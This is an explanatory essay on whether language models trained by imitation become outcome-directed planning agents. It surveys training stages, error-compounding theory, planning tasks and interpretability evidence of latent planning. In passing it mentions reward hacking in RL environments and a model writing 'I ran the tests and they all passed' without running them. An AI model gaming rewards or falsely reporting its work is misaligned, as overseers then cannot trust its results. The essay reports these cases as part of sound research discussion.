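# Will language models trained to imitate people become agents that plan for outcomes?

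## What separates an imitator from an agent that acts for outcomes?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their training from existing text, much of it written by people, and they learn to continue a text as its author might have. Researchers call this imitation learning, which means training a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. The chess and Go program AlphaZero learned this way, with no human games to copy.

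An outcome-directed agent chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. Many writers call such an agent "consequentialist." The usual way to build one is reinforcement learning (RL). The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's language models get their competence mainly from imitation, and that more dangerous, outcome-directed systems will come from a different kind of AI.

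Whether language models will become agents that plan for outcomes depends on what they lack that such agents have, whether developers will try to supply it, and how they could do it technically. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone may think that current models plan poorly and still expect companies to fix that soon, or may think that planning agents are easy to build but that few customers will want them.

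### The training stages

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a network with random weights and run it over trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher one. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down this loss:

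$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and x_{<t} for everything before token t. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same expression with the sign reversed, as a quantity to maximise. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data. The formula has no term for what happened after someone wrote the text, such as whether the advice in it worked.

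This stage produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given "What is the capital of Peru?" it may answer, or it may add four more quiz questions, since quizzes often look like that. Supervised fine-tuning, which is still imitation learning, addresses this by keeping the same loss but changing the text. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers or worked reasoning, and train the model to predict the tokens of the answer.

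RL from human feedback (RLHF) adds a reward. People compare the language model's answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. RL then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In RL on verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result instead. Nathan Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training. A model asked to add up all the primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77, and a model asked to write a function for Fibonacci numbers gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests. The same algorithms work for RLHF, where the reward is a learned estimate of what people prefer. Lambert adds that this clean distinction is mostly for teaching, because developers now mix checkable rewards with graded rubrics and tools.

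Developers do not always follow the textbook order of training stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them alternating between post-training techniques and tests until a model meets its specifications. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on RL, reports that they often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The most complete public record of a current recipe is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued with the same next-token objective on a further 1.9 trillion or so carefully chosen tokens, including records of agents working through tasks. It then used RL to train five versions of that model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version acted in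 an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five versions into one model, looked for remaining gaps, and closed them with a final round of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

So this model is trained by imitation, then RL, then imitation again. It also imitates more than human writing, since the K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data synthetically.

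Commercial models have a similar mixed history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training, and includes a section on reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend) in the model's RL environments. So "language model" now means a model that has had both kinds of training. A pure imitator has had no RL. It is either a base model or a base model with only supervised fine-tuning added, and few people use one today.

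### A walker on a map

A toy example shows what each kind of training can produce. A hundred people walk from Home to the Station while someone records their routes. Seventy go by the Mill, the Market, the Church and the Quay, which is five blocks. The other thirty go by the Park and the School to the Market, then straight to the Station, which is four. Nobody takes the three-block route by the Mill and the Market, although every street on it is in the recordings.

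Suppose an imitator sees only its current location and its destination, and learns how often the demonstrators took each turn. At Home it picks the Mill 70% of the time, and at the Market it picks the Station 30% of the time. Since it has no memory of how it reached the Market, it can combine the start of one recorded route with the end of the other. It therefore takes the short route with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and is equally likely to take a six-block route that nobody walked.

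| Route from Home to Station | Blocks | Demonstrators | Imitator without memory | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, Market, Church, Quay | 5 | 70% | 49% | near 0% |
| Park, School, Market | 4 | 30% | 9% | near 0% |
| Mill, Market | 3 | 0% | 21% | near 100% |
| Park, School, Market, Church, Quay | 6 | 0% | 21% | near 0% |
| Average length | | 4.7 | 4.7 | about 3 |

The imitator's average walk is exactly as long as the demonstrators'. It sometimes finds the short route by accident, but its training contains nothing about length that would make it prefer that route. An imitator that remembers its whole path, as a language model does within a text, can copy the demonstrators more closely, and if it copies them perfectly, it never takes the short route.

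RL can teach the forgetful imitator to take the short route if the reward falls by one for every block walked. About one in five of its walks takes three blocks and earns more than the average. Training raises the probability of the turns in those walks, so the short route comes up more often in the next batch, until the walker takes it nearly every time. The imitator with a perfect memory is a worse starting point because it never takes the short route, and *What Broke & Why* notes that RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". It first has to explore by sometimes taking a turn that no demonstrator would have taken at that point.

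A learner can also find the route without any new walks. The recordings show that the Market is two blocks from Home via the Mill, and that the Station is one block from the Market. A learner that works backwards from the Station, noting the fewest blocks left at each crossing, can join the two halves. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the established name "stitching" for combining segments of different recorded trajectories into one that the data does not contain. "Offline" means that the system learns from recorded actions and rewards and makes no attempts of its own.

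Experiments on small systems support the example. *Rethinking Optimal Transport in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a method on a shortest-path task with three poor demonstrations. The method combined the best parts of the demonstrations, while one tied to copying them produced something like their average. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared offline RL with copying in robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games. Offline RL could do significantly better where rewards were sparse or the data noisy. On long tasks, RL from sufficiently noisy, mediocre data could even beat copying from experts. The advantage depends on such conditions, so these results don't show that offline RL is better in general.

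*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match for language models. It treats planning as finding a path through a network of nodes. It proves that if a model's next step depends only on the current node and the target, as the forgetful walker's does, the supervised training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. For a combination of node and target that never occurs in the data, every output is equally optimal, so the model's behaviour there depends on chance and generalisation.

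Wang and colleagues then trained a one-layer model on a random graph of 100 nodes. The training data had ten sampled paths for each of about a fifth of the connected pairs, and they tested the model on the remaining pairs. More supervised training on the same paths lowered accuracy on the unseen pairs. Training with a reward for every valid path raised accuracy, because the model kept discovering correct paths that the original data lacked. Without a term to keep it near its starting point, the model ended up giving only one path per pair, and further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Any valid path earned the reward, so the model learned to find routes but not to shorten them. A one-layer network is also weak evidence about the size of the effect in a large one.

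Another of their theorems shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, with no other terms, the loss in RL is the same as the loss in supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just produced. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives the same result, up to a scaling factor, for the classic RL algorithm REINFORCE. So the difference between an imitator and a reward-trained system is the source of the examples, not the formula. A walker that copies a fixed set of townspeople stays at 4.7 blocks on average, while a walker that copies its own shortest walks, with a fresh batch each round, gets down to three.

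This matters for classifying real models. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes considers a company that fine-tunes its model on reasoning that another company's RLVR-trained model produced. The fine-tuning is imitation in form, but Byrnes counts it as RL because the reasoning came from RL. He thinks direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on people's comparisons without a reward model, usually has more in common with imitation, even though people often classify it as RLHF.

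### Training, computation and behaviour

Planning means choosing present actions based on a representation of later states or goals. Search means generating several possible courses of action and comparing them before choosing one. For example, a walker who pictures the Station and works back to a single route is planning. If the walker instead lists four routes, counts the blocks on each and picks the shortest, the walker is also searching.

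Neither follows from reward training. The trained walker may be only a table with entries such as "at Home, turn towards the Mill" and "at the Market, turn towards the Station". Such a walker takes the best route but represents nothing beyond the next corner. On an ordinary day, it looks the same from outside as a route-finding program in a car, which searches a map. If the town closes the street between the Market and the Station, the walker will still turn towards it until new rewards change the entry. The program can find a detour at once, though nobody trained it with rewards.

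It helps to ask separately how a system was trained, what it computes when it acts, and how it behaves, because evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the others. Good results over a long task show that a system behaves competently, but finding out whether it planned requires testing it on a changed map or looking inside the network. Knowing that a model learned by imitation doesn't settle whether it plans either, since the people it imitates often plan.

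Agents can be outcome-directed to different degrees. Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it is about the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. For example, a person may sincerely want to be a good friend and use all their intelligence to be one. Most people have both kinds of preference, and Byrnes thinks an AI could too. An agent can therefore plan very capably and still care about more than the final outcome.

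### From an observed token to an action

When the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks it is stranger than most people notice. For a language model, predicting a token and producing one are the same operation. To generate text with a base model, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process includes no check on whether the result is useful to the model.

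A person who watches someone else can't simply translate predictions into actions, because the brain predicts sights and sounds, whereas acting means sending commands to the arms and mouth. People do copy each other, but on Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, and that desire comes, perhaps indirectly and unconsciously, from the brain's own reward signals. In his example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A walker of this kind who sees seventy people turn towards the Church learns that the street is there and where it leads, but won't follow them without wanting to.

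Byrnes's claim about base models is better supported than his claim about people. Base models do turn predictions directly into output. His claim that all human copying comes from reward is a theory of the brain, which he illustrates here with everyday cases. A reader could doubt that theory and still accept what he says about pretraining.

He also qualifies the word "imitation". A model has to generalise to situations its data does not cover, and may do so in ways no human would. The data is also an odd sample of human conduct, since it includes a great deal of fiction and plain data dumps. Still, the contrast gives two explanations for a skilful action. An imitator takes it because a person would have done so in similar circumstances, while an outcome-directed agent takes it because it is part of a plan whose result the agent wants.

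Those explanations can overlap once a model can act. In the discussion under his 2026 essay, Byrnes says that a base model may well complete "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, which he does not yet consider a true goal. But if developers connect the model to tools, so that some of its output runs as commands, the same expectation about what comes next can turn into real goal-seeking action. He thinks this action still derives from pretraining and reflects the people in the data.

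## Can predicting human text produce planning, in theory?

Language models learn from text written by people who make plans. Recipes, chess commentaries, bug reports and war memoirs all describe people choosing steps to reach a goal. A model that infers the goal will usually predict the next step better than one that only tracks which words go together, so training on prediction rewards modelling people's plans.

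### Predicting a writer and being one

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to pick the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and can only predict the primes by factoring it. Similarly, the scientists who wrote a paper's results section had run the experiment, but the model has to predict the results from the methods. The model also has only one pass through its layers to predict each token, even in a line that someone may have spent an hour revising.

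If this is right, the loss keeps rewarding new abilities after a model has reached the level of the people who wrote the text, but the model may not display them. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes. She is less error-prone than her character, but the audience sees the character's mistakes. A base model with superhuman insight into the people who wrote its training text would likewise write much as they do, until someone found another use for that insight.

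Yudkowsky's post claimed that the training task is harder than being an actual human. One commenter called this comparison a type error, arguing that human brains also predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly is just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to answer people who think a model can't get smarter than the text it imitates. An objection that seems more serious is that a loss function can reward an ability that no network of realistic size will ever learn, and factoring large numbers is probably one of these. The argument removes a supposed limit on what prediction can teach, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much models learn in real training.

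A related view treats a base model as a simulator, a rule that continues a text one token at a time, somewhat as the laws of physics carry the world from one moment to the next. Characters in the text can have goals and plan for them, though the rule itself has none. The same model will continue a burglar's scheme or a detective's. According to a passage that one commenter quotes, what a model can learn is limited by what the data as a whole reveal about the world, not by the ability of the most capable demonstrator. Yudkowsky rejects both "simulator" and "imitator", because predicting how a flint will chip does not require being like a flint. The two views have similar consequences for planning, since both allow a network to learn how people get from goals to actions without having a goal of its own.

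Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that the phrase "next-token predictor" mixes up levels of description. At the level where the phrase describes an AI, a person is a predictor of sense data, and people still plan. This is a good argument against the idea that the training objective rules out planning, but it isn't evidence that language models do plan. Researchers have to look for that evidence inside trained networks.

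### From predictor to goal-seeker

A model can represent a plan without acting on it. Goal-directed behaviour can arise in a language model in at least five ways, most of which have already happened.

- The model can imitate an agent, and tools can carry out what it writes. This is now routine. How safe it is depends partly on whom the model imitates and whether it keeps their motives.
- Someone can state an outcome and ask the model which actions came before it. Researchers have built systems of this type, called decision transformers, for video games and simulated robots.
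- Prediction itself might come to involve goal-directed thinking. A network has limited computation and memory to spend on each text, and weighing the consequences of spending them one way or another might lower its loss. That habit could then generalise in ways nobody intended. This remains speculative.
- Developers can fine-tune the model with RL, as they now do with nearly every commercial model.
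- An outer program can ask the model what would follow from each of many possible actions, then take the best. Tree-of-thought methods, which let a model branch and backtrack, are an early version.

Of these, only RL changes the training objective. The others use what the model has already learned, so they depend on how well it learned to plan from prediction and how well it still plans once it acts on its own output. Formal work has found problems with both.

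### Errors that compound

A system that learns from demonstrations sees only the situations its demonstrators got into. One wrong turn can take it somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to take another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

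$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) and π̂ is the copy. J is the expected total cost over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, a copy agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time, but its extra penalty can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, a tenth of the worst possible score. For example, the copy could go wrong on the first step with probability 0.1 and never on the other 99, which still gives an average error rate of 0.001. If a wrong first step ruins the whole task, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly instead, the expected penalty is about 5, because a typical first mistake comes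 halfway through.

The remedy is to train the learner on situations that it causes itself. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, lets the current copy act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. They tried this on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The bound becomes

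$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, instead of 10. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as 100 and the advantage disappears. The comparison also flatters DAgger a little, because ε now refers to the learner's own situations, where 99.9% agreement is harder to reach.

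Pretraining offers no such correction, so language models might seem stuck with the quadratic penalty. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty is not inevitable. They look at the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a task, and not at the error rate per step. Until the first departure both are in the same situations, so it doesn't matter which of them is in control. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

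$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. J now stands for reward, not cost, R is the largest total reward available, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. Task length enters only through R.

If some number of demonstrations leaves a 10% chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a 100-step task, the expected loss is at most 10, as before. If the task is twice as long and the error rate stays at 0.001 per step, the quadratic bound rises to 40. On the new analysis, the same number of demonstrations still leaves about a 10% chance of departing, because each demonstration is twice as long and gives the copy more to learn from, so the expected loss is at most 20. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copies did no worse on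 longer tasks. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less consistent.

Two of the conditions fit language models well: they train on the logarithmic loss and use the same weights at every step. The others are doubtful. People don't always write the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary and every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations may still have to grow with the square of the length. The network must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when it can't, training on any objective that adds up losses token by token can produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor proportional to length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error grew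 strongly with length in simulated bodies, and suggests that the underlying cause is such a mismatch, more than a shortage of data. No network represents all the text on the internet exactly, so some growth in error with length is likely. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in robot control this growth can be exponential.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a popular version of this argument against language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that if each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token text has a more than 86% chance of containing at least one error. A commenter defending LeCun under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a model that wrongly writes in a chess analysis that the queen has been captured. The model then continues as if this were true, and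 its text becomes less and less like anything in a chess book. Others replied that people also make such mistakes but notice and correct them, and that a model could do the same in writing.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that by the same arithmetic, small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance at 693. They then tested whether errors are independent. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and had it keep a running total as the words came up one at a time, which required no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best of the first group,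 Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models also made more mistakes of their own at turn 100, as one would expect from a predictor that continues error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were no more resistant, but "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not have the problem. In a harder test, with many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it couldn't write out its reasoning, while its thinking version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Thinking models have had RL, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone would have produced the same ability. It does show that compounding errors are not a fixed limit on models that produce one token at a time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the assumption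 that errors are independent a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. Real runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

### A plan that next-token training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument misses a deeper problem. The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well and only makes errors when carrying out the plan. If so, a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct those errors. But they built a task where the model never learns the plan during training.

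Five roads lead out of a town square. Each passes through several villages without branching, and one of them ends at the station. The model receives all the stretches of road in random order, with the names of the square and the station, and has to write out the route between them. Trying the roads one by one would work, but it's easier to start at the station, work back village by village to the square, and then reverse the list.

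In training, the model is given the correct villages so far and predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. This allows a shortcut. Given the second village on the route, the model can find the third by looking for the stretch of road that starts there, without considering the station. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The model soon learns to predict every village this way except the first, where five roads are open and it can identify the right one only by working out the whole route.

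By then the network has only the first village left to learn from, and it can learn little from that. To predict the first village, it has to chain several look-ups correctly. One wrong look-up makes the answer useless, so a near miss earns no reward. With ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, there would be 100,000 possible combinations.

The experiments support this. The researchers used 200,000 examples to train small transformers from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different type of network. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a road at random, which is right 20% of the time with five roads. When the researchers forced a random first village on a model, it almost always followed that road to the end, wherever it led. When they trained the models to write the route backwards,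 starting from the station, accuracy rose sharply and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. So the networks were able to learn the easy method, but predicting the route forwards had prevented them from learning it. Hiding the earlier villages during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, though on most graphs the models couldn't fit even the training data.

Later work has reproduced the failure and found several ways to avoid it. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models that predict several tokens ahead solve graphs of this type that next-token models fail on. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token models also failed on a graph with five paths of length five, while a model with an added loss on the order of upcoming tokens got every route right. Diffusion language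 models, which can fill in tokens out of order, reached near-perfect accuracy in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), though some training runs got stuck. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found that hiding the earlier answer tokens works inconsistently.

It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary text. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a minimal adversarial example, so the task shows that this failure can happen, not that it is common. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that novels have the same structure, because an author may settle a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page. However, much human text includes the intermediate steps. If the training text had traced the route back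 from the station before stating it, every step would have been an easy look-up. Next-token training is therefore most likely to miss plans that people made in their heads and never wrote down.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Even a perfect predictor can go wrong when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

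As a predictor the model does well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it sees the expert choose box 1 it correctly infers that the prize is there. Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random, and then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's. Writing θ for the box with the prize and a for the box chosen, it computes the first of these when it should use the second:

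$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \tfrac12$$

The "do" marks an action that someone set without knowing θ, so the action carries no information about where the prize was. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to a prize but gets a frog half the time. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts the expert exactly.

Something similar can happen in text. People who write "I ran the tests and they all passed" have usually run the tests. A model that writes this sentence without running anything may then continue as though the tests had passed, because that is how such texts continue in its training data.

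Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own outputs as interventions and only outside inputs as evidence. They show that a network can learn this distinction if it is trained with counterfactual error signals for actions. The problem also disappears when the model can see whatever the expert knew, which rich observations often reveal. For example, a coding agent that actually runs the tests and reads the output gets the kind of information the expert had.

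The same flaw affects the method of stating an outcome and asking the model for the actions that led to it. A model asked for a record that ends in a prize still has no information about which box holds the prize, so its choice of box is a guess, yet it still predicts success with certainty.

### Beating the demonstrators

Even with these obstacles, an imitator need not do worse than the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They also proved that sampling at low temperature can make this possible. Sampling at temperature τ raises the probability of each possible output to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, so a low temperature favours the outputs that were already most likely.

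Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among three blunders. A model that copies them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a sampling temperature of 0.5 this rises to 57%, at 0.2 to 91%, and near zero to almost 100%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, which is the best one here because the other players are split among different blunders. Even a player who is wrong in most positions can contribute to a policy that is right in nearly all of them. Strictly speaking, the model is no longer imitating, since no player in the data is so consistent, but it has improved without any reward.

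Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In skill selection, the model draws on different experts for different questions. In skill generalisation, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could. They studied these with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help models outperform their sources.

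Voting works only where the best choice is also the most common one. On the town map, most people set out towards the Mill, and most of those leaving the Market go on to the Church. At a temperature near zero, the forgetful walker always makes both turns, so it always takes the five-block route, which is slightly longer than the townspeople's average, and never the three-block one.

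## What planning has been found in language models?

Researchers have found that language models plan only a short way ahead within their activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). When they can write out their reasoning, the best models now solve planning puzzles about as well as programs built to solve them.

### What counts as latent planning

Latent planning is planning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. Much of the early evidence came from probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict features of an answer before the model had written it, and found that the probes worked better on larger models within each family.

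Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such predictions aren't enough to show planning. The output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict far ahead, but the program doesn't plan. A probe may also pick up information the model never uses. They therefore require the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word later, with at least one other token in between (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning).

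In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than the more common "a", a model has to use the fact that "accountant" is coming. They tested five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects that Claude 4 Sonnet had generated and they had filtered by hand, rewriting some. All five models were usually right when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest still always chose "a", the middle two did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter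 model was right more than 80% of the time. In a similar test with numbers, some smaller models correctly calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

To see how the models did this, the researchers used transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" became active before the article and strengthened other features that promote "an". The researchers then changed these features directly:

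- When they switched off the planning features in cases the model had got right, "an" became less likely.
- When they multiplied the features by five in cases it had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.
- Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which the models favour by default.
- Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

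The "accountant" feature might directly raise the probability of "an", with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features. Boosting the planning features then hurt as often as it helped, which is evidence against a direct effect. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. They reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning. Even if they are right, the model plans only one word beyond the next one.

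### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming is easier for a model that plans further ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end.

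The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features, which led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green", which fits neither the rhyme nor the subject, changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time, and often changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, a poem about moonlight came to include "the path of a lone white rabbit".

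These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues present them as examples, not as an estimate of how often models plan. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker planning in Qwen-3 than the earlier study had found in Claude. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they were planning forwards. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words had. These models typically began the second line with little planning and then, near its end, retrieved the rhyme sound from the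 first line. They did show signs of planning over short phrases, such as "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes, and added it at a single token in the first line of a couplet. Steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also tested for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to fit a planned rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

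Maar and colleagues tested whether a line favours its own rhyme more than chance would predict, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line favours the new rhyme more than the old line did. The second test is harder to pass, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Model size also matters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no planning when Gemma-2-2B wrote a rhyming poem, only cues of sound and theme that combined late in the line.

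Maar and colleagues also found planning in base models, which have had no RL, though generally less than in the versions with instruction training. So predicting text can teach a network to choose a word in advance and lead up to it, at least over one line of verse.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan ahead, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model predicts "a". A model trained with reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistake.

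### Plans inside game-playing networks

Networks trained by RL on games offer a comparison, because researchers can check a decoded plan against the board. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had only rewards and a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one move to the next. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a search program.

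For each square, a probe read whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these readings formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate.

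Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations so that its plan used the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. When they edited the planned route of a box, 56% to 81% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

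These plans can be long. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the network's planning algorithm. Some of its connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model (a learned predictor of an action's results). When a planned route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

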